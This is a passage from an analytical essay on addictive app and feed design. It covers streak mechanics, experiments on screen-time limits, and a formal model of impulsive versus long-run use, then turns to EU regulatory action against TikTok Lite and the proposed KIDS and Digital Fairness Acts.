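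Jackson Shuttleworth, who manages Duolingo's retention product team, said the company ran more than 600 experiments on streaks in four years. His remarks appear in extracts from the business programme *Lenny's Podcast* on the site Lenny Distilled. He said that retention jumps with each extra day up to the seventh, when loss aversion sets in. He would give users more flexibility at the start of a streak and less once it is long. This makes commercial sense because beginners lose little by leaving, but it also means that the rules get stricter as missing a day becomes more painful for the user.

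The jump in retention is weaker evidence than the experiments, because keen learners are more likely both to reach day seven and to stay. The same problem affects Duolingo's statement that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to complete their course.

One of Shuttleworth's findings fits sophisticated users, who are aware of their own present bias, better than naive ones. Duolingo lets learners commit to a streak of a certain length, and adding a button to decline was "a huge win", according to the extracts on Lenny Distilled. Shuttleworth attributed much of the feature's effect to learners deliberately saying that they wanted the goal.

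On Snapchat, a streak is the number of days in a row that two users have kept in contact. Missing a day therefore ends the streak for both of them, and users aren't working toward finishing a course. The New Mexico Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit against Snap that streaks let users "promote their obsessive use of the platform". techyes (2024) reported on internal messages in the unsealed complaint, including one in which an employee wrote, "Wow, we should have more addicting features like this". Lawyers pick messages that help their case, and this one shows that someone at Snap noticed the effect but not how large it was. Streaks are also among the features at issue in a later suit, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Announces Lawsuit Against Snapchat*.

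### After the streak breaks

People who break a streak may already have been losing interest, so comparing them with people who keep theirs isn't enough to show the effect of breaking a streak. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) avoided this problem in seven studies with more than 4,000 participants by changing what the log of people's behaviour showed while keeping the behaviour itself the same.

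In one experiment, participants logged three strength exercises in an app and then did a fourth. The researchers told some of them that the app had not logged the fourth. Given a choice between another strength exercise and a different type, 66.2% of those with an intact streak chose strength, compared with 57.9% of those with a broken one.

An experiment with language questions suggests that gap of about 8 percentage points arises both because intact streaks encourage people and because broken ones discourage them. When the app highlighted streaks, people with an intact streak in Portuguese were more likely to continue with Portuguese, and people with a broken streak were less likely to. A break discouraged participants more when they blamed themselves for it. In another experiment, with games, a chance to repair the streak brought some people back, though not as many as kept playing with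 an intact streak.

Silverman and Barasch argue that keeping up a logged streak becomes a goal in its own right, so breaking it feels like failure. Their experiments mostly measured what people chose to do next after a handful of exercises or questions, so they are weak evidence about whether people leave an app after losing a 300-day streak.

Evidence on long streaks comes mainly from interviews. Ingalls, Larade and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 recreational runners for *The dark side of streaking*, all of whom had run every day for at least 100 days before their streak ended. Some had run while injured to keep their streak, and one said he had ended up doing the minimum. After their streaks ended, they felt sadness, anger or relief, and several described something like grief. Every runner who was physically able still ran regularly, and most had started a new streak. But the researchers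 recruited them through a Facebook group for streak runners, which people who had given up running were probably not reading.

*When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues, 2022) quotes a Duolingo forum user whose brother, unlike the runners, abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak. The runners may have had more reason to run than the brother had to practise, but one anecdote and 17 volunteers are too little evidence to tell.

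Apps can also reduce what users lose by taking a break, without charging them to repair a streak. According to sheets.works, Apple lets people pause their activity rings for up to 90 days without breaking their award streak, and the language app Babbel automatically applies up to two free freezes a week. Apps can also count total days instead of consecutive ones, in which case the brother would still have had his 110. A trial listed on Syfrah is designed to compare the two kinds of count in a 30-day health app.

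### When the number becomes the aim

Whether a streak helps a user depends on what she gets from the extra visits. Suppose a lesson takes a learner 1 unit of effort today and brings her 1.4 units of benefit later. With β = 1/2, the benefit feels like 0.7, so without a streak she keeps putting the lesson off. If losing her streak would feel like a loss of 0.5, she does the lesson and gains 0.4 a day by her long-run preferences. Now suppose she has finished the course, so further lessons are worth nothing, and losing her now longer streak would feel like a loss of 2. She still does a lesson every day, and each one leaves her worse off by 1.

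Alison Nicholson, a Duolingo user who appeared on the Charles Schwab podcast, took up Spanish after moving to Spain. Her streak was well over 1,000 days when she finished the course. She kept practicing partly to protect the streak, sometimes rushing through a lesson shortly before midnight, though she said she was no longer learning anything new and would do better to chat to people in her village.

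In May 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed streak counters from user profiles without warning, creating something close to an experiment. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) analysed the activity of 433,138 developers. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017.

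Developers in long streaks also made fewer token efforts after GitHub removed the counters. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with a single contribution fell from 36% to 32%. Moldon and colleagues had no similar group that kept its counters, so other changes during the year may explain part of both declines. They also studied developers who had joined public challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Many still reached 100 days without a counter, and many then stopped before day 105. These developers seem not to have needed GitHub's counter to reach their own goal.

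A streak count conflicts most clearly with a user's aim in one sec, an app people install to cut down on social media. When they try to open a social media app, one sec makes them wait six seconds and then choose whether to resist or give in. In *Harm, Tradeoffs, and Behavioral Consequences in Social Choices*, Hillegass (2024) reports a six-week field experiment that she ran with Silverman and others on 799 new users. One group saw a message whenever they had resisted three or more times in a row, and a control group saw no messages about streaks.

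Hillegass estimates that the message raised the likelihood of resisting again by 28.1%. But the streak counted attempts rather than days, so a user could lengthen it by trying to open social media more often and resisting. People in the streak group made an average of 517 attempts over the six weeks, compared with 375 in the control group, although a difference that large could still be chance (p = 0.073). One analysis also found that the streak group gave in about once more per day than the control group, even though they had installed the app to give in less. That result was no longer statistically significant after accounting for differences between users and between apps.

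Users with streaks still rated one sec as more fun and less frustrating than the control group did, and 25.6% of them had no recorded activity after the second week, compared with 37.4% of the control group. A company that looked only at retention would call the feature a success, even if it did nothing to reduce the time people spent on social media.

Duolingo's published figures have the same limitation, since they measure use and course completion, not how well people speak a language. Some users do lose sight of the language. One of the 15 learners whom Hadi Mogavi and colleagues interviewed had spent many nights collecting points and came to see real learning as an obstacle. The interviewees were chosen because they had misused the app's game features, so the interviews show how this happens but not how often. The researchers also cite a study in which such features improved students'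 performance by up to 89%, but that is the best result for game features in general and doesn't isolate the effect of streaks.

Duolingo's ordinary lesson scores can't show whether streaks help people learn. Learners choose what to study and how often to review, so two people with the same score may know very different amounts. *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* (Portnoff, Gustafson et al., 2021) explains that the company developed ways to insert test questions into the app for this reason. Duolingo could turn streaks off for a random group of learners and use those questions to find out whether the others had learned more or only visited more often.

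## Feeds that maximise time spent

A Duolingo lesson ends after a few minutes, but a feed has no last item. When one video finishes, the next often starts automatically. The designer can keep a viewer watching without a prize by predicting well what she won't skip. Platforms make these predictions from behaviour, such as what people click and how long they watch. This works well for users as long as they watch only what they want to watch.

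Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that tries to make users happy and has no interest in holding them longer than they would like. It goes wrong only because it treats what users do as evidence of what they want. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

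### Two selves and one feed

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a long-run self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. When it does, the user goes on to the next item whatever her long-run self wants. Otherwise, the long-run self chooses whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues judge the session by the long-run self's preferences, which is a debatable standard.

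Three more numbers describe those preferences. An item is worth v on average, and whatever the user would do elsewhere with the same time is worth W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each still takes up time worth W.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.2 and q = 0.9. On average she wants 1/(1 − q) = 10 items, each worth 0.2 more than her alternative, for a net gain of 2. She would take these items anyway, so p makes no difference to them. After that, she takes at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. These probabilities add up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items, each of which costs her 1. In general:

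session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.66 | 1.94 | 11.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 if she came | 0 | −0.33 if she came |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.66 lengthens the user's session by less than one item and removes 94% of its value. At p = 2/3 the value is zero, and above that she is better off not opening the app. Her long-run self makes that decision before her impulsive self has any item to react to, and in the model she correctly foresees how the session would go. As p rises, her use therefore climbs slowly and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

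They also proved that whenever p is the only thing a platform can change, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net gain of exactly zero, as in the example.

Present bias is one reason why an impulsive self might prevail, although the model doesn't use β. Suppose the immediate pleasure of an item varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the time spent on it leaves the viewer worse off by 1 tomorrow. She would take none of these items without present bias, but with β = 0.75 she takes those with a pleasure above 0.75, or one in four. If the platform then drops every item with a pleasure below 0.5, she takes half of what remains, so p doubles even though her bias hasn't changed.

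Short items make this easier. Earlier, a viewer with β = 1/2 watched an hour of video in ten-minute pieces, each worth 3 to her at once but losing her sleep worth 4. Suppose she had instead had to choose between going to bed and watching an hour-long film to the end. The first ten minutes would count as 3 and the other fifty as ½ × 15 = 7.5, a total of 10.5, but the lost sleep would count as ½ × 24 = 12, so she would go to bed. In research slides on short videos and self-control, Bao also looks at the role of a temptation's length.

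### Why session length misleads

Suppose a platform starts with p = 0, so that sessions last ten items on average and are worth 2. It tests two changes. One makes the feed more compulsive and raises p to 0.5. The other keeps the content interesting for longer and raises q from 0.9 to about 0.909. Both lengthen the average session to 11 items, but the first cuts the session's value to 1 while the second raises it to 2.2. If the platform compares only average session lengths, it will rate the two changes equally.

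A higher p can be good for the user, because content that grabs attention may also be better. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.2 + 0.4p. The value of a session then grows from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.84. Sessions keep getting longer over this range, from 10 items to 11 and then to more than 15. A platform guided by session length would therefore do well at first, but could not tell from that measure when to stop raising p.

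Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when users have no impulsive self. A session of ten items that each bring a net 0.2 is worth more than a longer session of fifteen that each bring 0.1. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. They prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, the most engaging content has either a higher p than the best, or a higher q and a lower v.

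Some services show a menu of thumbnails instead of a single stream. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is also a new temptation. If each has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one will is 67% for a menu of five and 83% for a menu of eight. More options also give the long-run self something better to pick. In this version of the model, a platform that maximises session length tends to show more options than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found a case in which it shows fewer.

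### Paying people to scroll less

The model doesn't establish how much real use is unwanted. The most thorough attempt to measure this is an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran between March and July 2020 and reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Their results cover 1,933 Android users who installed an app that recorded their screen time. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

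For three weeks, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use, up to $150. Separately, they gave a random 60% a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When time ran out, the tool closed the app, and most participants then had to wait before they could extend the limit, or couldn't extend it at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid.

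The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it was in force. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group offered the bonus still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues read this as habit formation, meaning that use today increases the desire to use tomorrow. Participants predicted the lasting effect quite accurately. Yet in the three weeks between learning about the bonus and its start, they reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day, even though cutting down early would have made the bonus easier to earn.

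The time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. About 89% of those who had the tool set limits that would have constrained their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. A person who expects to follow her own plans has no reason to pay for such limits, so many participants must have been at least partly sophisticated. Participants also seem to have been a little naive, because the control group repeatedly underestimated its future use, by 6 minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded people of their recent use.

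Users spent around half of the time saved by the limits on other apps on the same phone. The researchers detected no such shift with the bonus, and they don't know why the two differed.

### From 16% to 31%

The main estimate is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. It comes from a model in which temptation makes an app more appealing at the moment of choice, and so plays the same role as β. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. Based on how strongly use responded to the bonus, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have the same effect. This charge is the measure of temptation. Participants' forecasts suggest that they underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

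Habit roughly doubles the 24-minute effect of temptation. According to the estimates, an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to 0.34 extra minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after that, and about 0.49 in total. Those minutes lead to more use in turn, so the long-run effect is 24/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes.

If habit works as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people lost the habit. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The conflict casts doubt on the 31%, which depends on the model, but not on the 16%, which the experiment measured directly. Both figures could still be too low, because they treat the limits as if they removed all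 temptation, and participants often extended them.

People also vary widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The monetary loss per person is small because users value the unwanted minutes almost as much as the alternative. The researchers put the cost at $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the tool. Across 254 million American users, that comes to about $20 billion a year. According to the brief, people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. It cites estimates that single platforms bring American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

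The two-selves model allows for the same combination. If 31% of a session is unwanted and the user wants ten items, she takes about 4.5 more than she wants. With v = 1.2 she would have left long before the excess got that large, but with v above 1.45 she has good reason to keep coming.

The experiment has other limits. It took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, included no one under 18 and could not track use on other devices. Short-video feeds have also spread widely since 2020. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US adult population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

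### Limits, delays and pop-ups

Most tools built into phones are weaker than the one in the experiment. Apple's and Google's let people override a limit immediately. *SwitchTube*, a 2026 paper on a tool with commitments that users can adjust, cites earlier findings that stricter tools are generally better at cutting screen time. But people may abandon a tool that is too strict, so *SwitchTube* treats finding the right level as a problem common to all such designs.

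A short delay may be a good compromise. The viewer with β = 1/2 gives in when more video is available immediately, but plans to stop when it is still in the future. She will therefore go to bed if she has to wait a few minutes to extend her limit, provided that the wait lasts longer than what she treats as "now". She can still get past the limit when she has a good reason to. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants a delay of zero, two, five or twenty minutes, or allowed them no extension at all. Allcott and colleagues say in their 2026 brief that they are studying the results with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

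*Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an article in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes experiments suggesting that a generous time limit can increase use. In the last one, participants chose a limit of three to four minutes, chose one of 10 to 40 seconds, or had no limit. Those with the lower limit spent less time than those with none. People may treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. That would fit the larger experiment, where people set tight limits that, if never extended, would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day.

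*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to interrupt people scrolling through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. The study followed 104 people for a week. After 15 minutes without a break, an app chose one interruption at random: a pop-up suggesting a break, dark spots that gradually covered the screen, or vibration that steadily increased. People typically stopped 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds after the vibration began and 56 seconds after the first spots.

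The two-selves model predicts this speed for people who have already had enough. In the model, a pop-up lets the long-run self decide whether to continue, and that self chooses to leave. However, the study had no group without an interruption, so it can't show how many people would have stopped anyway. Participants also earned $0.60 for each questionnaire, which appeared once they stopped scrolling after an interruption. The payment gave them a reason to stop quickly, but it was the same for all three designs.

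The pop-up had its biggest advantage among impulsive participants, who also rated it more highly than the gradual designs. Less impulsive participants rated all three designs about the same. Participants who didn't act on the pop-up straight away soon rated it lower, whereas ratings of the dark spots took longer to fall. People were scrolling again within five minutes after about 14% of the interrupted sessions. The true figure is probably higher, because the app recorded a return only if it led to another 15 minutes of scrolling.

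The content of the interruption may not matter much. In a laboratory study of 84 people, *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) tested an app that periodically interrupted short videos with the viewer's live image, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. The study found that cues related to the self helped people stop, but the version people most wanted to use was the black screen, which was included as a control. Participants said they preferred their faint reflection in it to a live picture of their face.

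All these studies recruited people who agreed to try a tool or to let an app record their scrolling, and even the longest followed them for only a few months. Although the tools succeeded in these studies, people rarely use them on their own. Only about 5% of those who took the first survey in the 2020 experiment already used an app to limit their phone use. The researchers helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal, and they think the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help. In the brief, they suggest that governments could require platforms to prompt people to set limits, or to give them a default limit that they can change or turn off.

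### Separating wanted from impulsive use

Many platforms survey users about their satisfaction, but they get far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose using surveys to find out where engagement is a reliable sign of satisfaction, and relying on behavioural data only there. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should give session length less weight.

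A platform has to compare versions of the feed, because comparing sessions can mislead. With v = 1.2, q = 0.9 and p = 0.66, the average session is worth almost nothing. Yet by the paper's formula, sessions of 30 items are worth about 2.7 on average, while sessions of 10 items are worth about −0.7. The very long sessions are mostly those in which the user kept wanting more. A platform that found its longest sessions to be the most satisfying could wrongly conclude that its feed was serving users well, even though the feed had removed nearly all the value of the average session.

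Platforms can also ask people how long they want to stay and compare that with how long they actually stay. In the model, the gap equals the p/(1 − p) unwanted items. The gap is useful to measure, but it makes a poor target because a platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

Return visits provide information that session length doesn't. Suppose the value of users' alternatives, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while v and q stay at 1.2 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, everyone visits and sessions last 11 items. At p = 0.8, sessions last 14 items, but only 71% of users still visit, so total use is 9% lower. A platform that averages session length over its visitors sees a 27% improvement. Each user quits from one day to the next, but users quit at different values of p, so total use declines gradually and the platform might never notice anyone leaving suddenly.

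Design changes can help test whether people are staying on impulse. If many leave as soon as a break reminder appears, they probably were. Autoplay has the opposite effect, because it gives the long-run self fewer chances to step in. If turning it on greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affects science videos, gossip probably has the higher p. Kleinberg and colleagues add that platforms could track how many people choose to add break reminders to their own feeds. If that number rises while a platform is optimising for engagement, users are probably getting less out of the platform.

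The most direct evidence of whether a feature exploits present bias is what people choose in advance. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues define an addictive feature as one that people use in the moment but would rather not have when choosing in advance. An engaging feature also increases use, but people would choose to have it. To apply this test, a platform could ask users in the morning whether they want autoplay on that evening, then compare their answers with how much they watch when it is on.

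Users might also try to train the feed themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose long-run self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts she will spend the most time on. Suppose she stays with gossip for ten minutes and with science videos, which she values more, for four. If she opens everything, she will get only gossip. To change that, she has to open gossip less than 40% of the time.

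Each time a user refuses a recommendation, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proved that the effort is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the feed ends up steering everyone else. This can require considerable foresight, which people who overweight the present tend to lack. Adding a small button that only registers a lack of interest substantially reduces the foresight required, though using it takes an extra click.

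### Whether the risk of losing users is enough

Platforms make no money from people who have left, so they already have a reason to keep users happy. The two-selves model partly supports this objection. In the example with different alternatives, a platform that maximises total use raises p only to 2/3, because going higher would lose more viewing from people who leave than it would gain from those who stay. At p = 2/3, the average user gets a net benefit of 3 per session. She would get 4.5 if p were zero, so the risk of losing users preserves about two-thirds of her benefit.

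That protection is uneven. It depends on the users closest to leaving, who get nothing from their visits at p = 2/3. It also depends on W. If a user's alternative to one compulsive feed is another, she gains little by leaving and will put up with more.

The threat of quitting restrains the feed even less when users are naive, because they don't leave when they should. Suppose a user with W = 1 expects to take a quarter fewer unwanted items than she will, which loosely matches how far people in the 2020 experiment underestimated temptation. She keeps coming back until p reaches about 0.73, at which point each session leaves her worse off by 0.67. If she judged by how past visits had turned out, she would leave sooner.

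*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that plans for users who might leave. Each item brings in some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, which determines how likely she is to visit next time. A user who has stopped visiting may come back, but the platform can't influence her in the meantime.

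One of their examples shows how this affects the platform's incentives. A satisfied user has a 99% chance of visiting the next day, and a lukewarm one has a 60% chance. The platform earns 1 from each visit and multiplies earnings by 0.9 for each day of delay. If users who miss a day never return, a satisfied user is worth about 9.2 and a lukewarm one 2.2, so the platform would give up as much as 7 to win the lukewarm user over. If users who miss a day still have the same chance of visiting the next day, the values are 9.9 and 6.4, and winning the lukewarm user over is worth only 3.5.

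Users can get better treatment when they are less likely to return after leaving, even though the platform earns less. Calvano and colleagues note that apps with push notifications can bring people back more easily than websites without them. By the same logic, an app with effective notifications loses less from a bad session. They also note that people who switch to a more addictive rival seldom return, so the pressure to treat users well may fall mostly on the less addictive service.

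The risk of losing a user does not always make the platform treat her better. Sometimes the most profitable policy is to show her whatever earns the most until she quits. If winning over the lukewarm user would cost 7, leaving her as she is would be worth 2.2, and a burst of advertising that drove her away for good would bring in 3, the platform would choose the advertising.

The platform in this model knows how its content affects the chance of a return visit. A real platform has to learn this from tests, and a test lasting a few weeks can detect longer sessions but will miss people who leave months later. Competition may not make up for this. Allcott and colleagues argue in the brief that people join the networks others already use, so a few networks hold most of the audience and may have less reason to compete on what is good for users. They want platforms to share usage data with independent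 researchers, who could then study how design changes affect people over time.

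## TikTok Lite and the law on addictive design

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, a new version of its app that, unlike most feeds, paid viewers. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. According to *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024), the rewards programme was for users over 18, who could exchange points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok coins for tipping creators. TikTok capped the rewards at about one euro a day and the paid viewing at about an hour.

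### What a euro an hour can do

A euro an hour can keep someone watching videos, even though hardly anyone would do it as a job for that wage, because the euro adds to the pleasure of the videos. Suppose an hour of video late in the evening is worth €2 to a viewer now, and the lost sleep will leave her €3.80 worse off tomorrow. With β = 0.75, the lost sleep feels like €2.85, so without a payment she goes to bed. A euro paid on the spot raises the value of staying to €3, so she watches. By her long-run preferences, she is €0.80 worse off, even counting the euro.

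As with the app reward for staying up late, a day's delay would remove the effect. The euro would feel like €0.75, and she would go to bed. Points fall somewhere between immediate and delayed payment, because they appear at once but the voucher comes later. The programme therefore has its full effect only on people who enjoy collecting points.

TikTok Lite users could collect what they earned, so their rewards were not exploitative in the way that the €10 Alice's family promised her was. If the programme harmed them, it did so through later consequences.

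The cap also means that only people who watch for less than an hour a day, such as new or occasional users, have a reason to stay longer. Someone who already watches for two hours gets the euro without watching any more. TikTok could fairly call the cap a safeguard, but a company that wanted to recruit viewers cheaply would also choose one.

The closest evidence comes from Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, in which paying people $2.50 for each hour of reduced use cut their use by 56 minutes a day. If people respond in proportion to the payment, and as strongly to being paid to watch as to being paid to cut back, a euro an hour would add about 24 minutes a day for a user below the cap. The bonus had a lasting effect, which suggests that a short-lived programme could also leave a habit behind. These are rough guesses, since the experiment involved American adults, cash and several apps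 at once.

### What the Commission alleged

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on the duties of online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large, including TikTok. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. They must also send the Commission a risk assessment before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

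On 17 April 2024 the Commission asked TikTok for details of its assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission request for information to TikTok*. The Commission extended its deadlines, but TikTok still did not send the required information (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said the app could be "as addictive as cigarettes", according to SiliconANGLE's *EU opens probe into ‘toxic’ TikTok Lite and addiction concerns* (2024). On 24 April TikTok itself suspended the programme.

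The formal allegation was narrower than Breton's remark. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) describes a concern that TikTok launched the programme without first diligently assessing its risks, particularly its addictive effect, and without effective measures to reduce them. The Commission said only that the programme "may stimulate addictive behaviour". It worried most about minors, which assumes that some would get past the age limit.

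On 5 August, 105 days after opening the proceedings, the Commission closed them by making two promises from TikTok legally binding. TikTok would permanently withdraw the programme from the EU, and it would not launch another that circumvented the withdrawal. Breaking either promise would itself breach the DSA and could lead to a fine. This was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA. Lacourt (2024) notes in *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* that the commitments were also the first the Commission had accepted from a very large platform.

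TikTok did not concede a breach, and the Commission never ruled on whether there had been one. The missing assessment is weak evidence about the programme's effects, because a company can also fail to file one for a harmless feature. The Commission did not have to show that the payments made anyone watch compulsively, that children had joined, or that the capped payments did more harm than the ordinary feed, which TikTok left running. No one settled how different a new reward would have to be to avoid counting as circumvention.

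### The features nobody pays for

The Commission was already investigating TikTok's main app in proceedings it had opened in February 2024 (JURIST, *European Commission launches formal proceedings against TikTok under Digital Services Act*, 2024). Those proceedings stayed open after the Lite case ended.

Almost two years later, on 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the main app's addictive design breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. It said the app could put users into "autopilot mode" by "rewarding" them with new content. In this account, the reward is the next video, which arrives at once, rather than a voucher.

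Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok would have to change its design or risk a fine of up to 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

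In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook. Their owner, Meta, must change key features or face a fine that could run into billions of euros, according to NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026). The Commission also issued preliminary findings that month on how TikTok protects minors.

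On 6 November the European Commission turned to what TikTok's feed recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it she gets, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission again relied on Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

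All these findings are preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The cases have moved far more slowly than the TikTok Lite case, probably because more is at stake. TikTok could drop a weeks-old programme in two countries and lose little, whereas one official told journalists that the November case was "addressing a business model".

### Two proposed European laws

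The European Parliament asked for legislation on addictive design in December 2023 (European Parliament, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission has now proposed two laws. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The first, the KIDS Act of September 2026, covers minors. Article 9 would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or running their services in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the designs the Act names: autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose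 benefits. A streak that resets to zero could fall under the last of these. Platforms would have to follow the rules for every user unless they had established that the user was over 18.

The proposal would also restrict children aged 13 and 14 to "mini accounts" set up by a parent, which would limit them to an hour of social media a day, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

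The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults too. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17 mainly requires an off switch. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

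Another clause in the proposal may matter as much as the switch. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", though the term suggests a purchase. EU consumer law forbids practices that distort such decisions, so a design that keeps a viewer watching could be unfair even if she spends no money.

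Neither proposal is law, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself.

Present bias gives some reason to doubt that an off switch would help. Users who don't recognize their own present bias may put off looking for the switch, as people put off cancelling a gym membership, unless using it takes just one obvious tap.

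A user who turns autoplay off can turn it back on at eleven at night. The switch would protect her better if turning a feature back on took effect only the next day, as raising a limit did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If features were off by default, she wouldn't have to turn them off herself, but a well-timed prompt could still get her to turn them on.

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that the controls will be confusing and that users will blame the law, as with cookie banners. Article 29 of the proposal would ban interface designs that undermine compliance. She also asks whether companies might defend an otherwise unlawful design by pointing to a switch.

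In the Commission's consultation, 78% of respondents wanted addictive features off by default for minors and 58% wanted them off for everyone, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. These figures are weak evidence of general opinion because people chose to take part, and Domínguez de Olazábal attributes the 58% to respondents who already supported EU action.

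### Juries and state laws in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore focus on design, arguing that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling are themselves defective or negligently designed.

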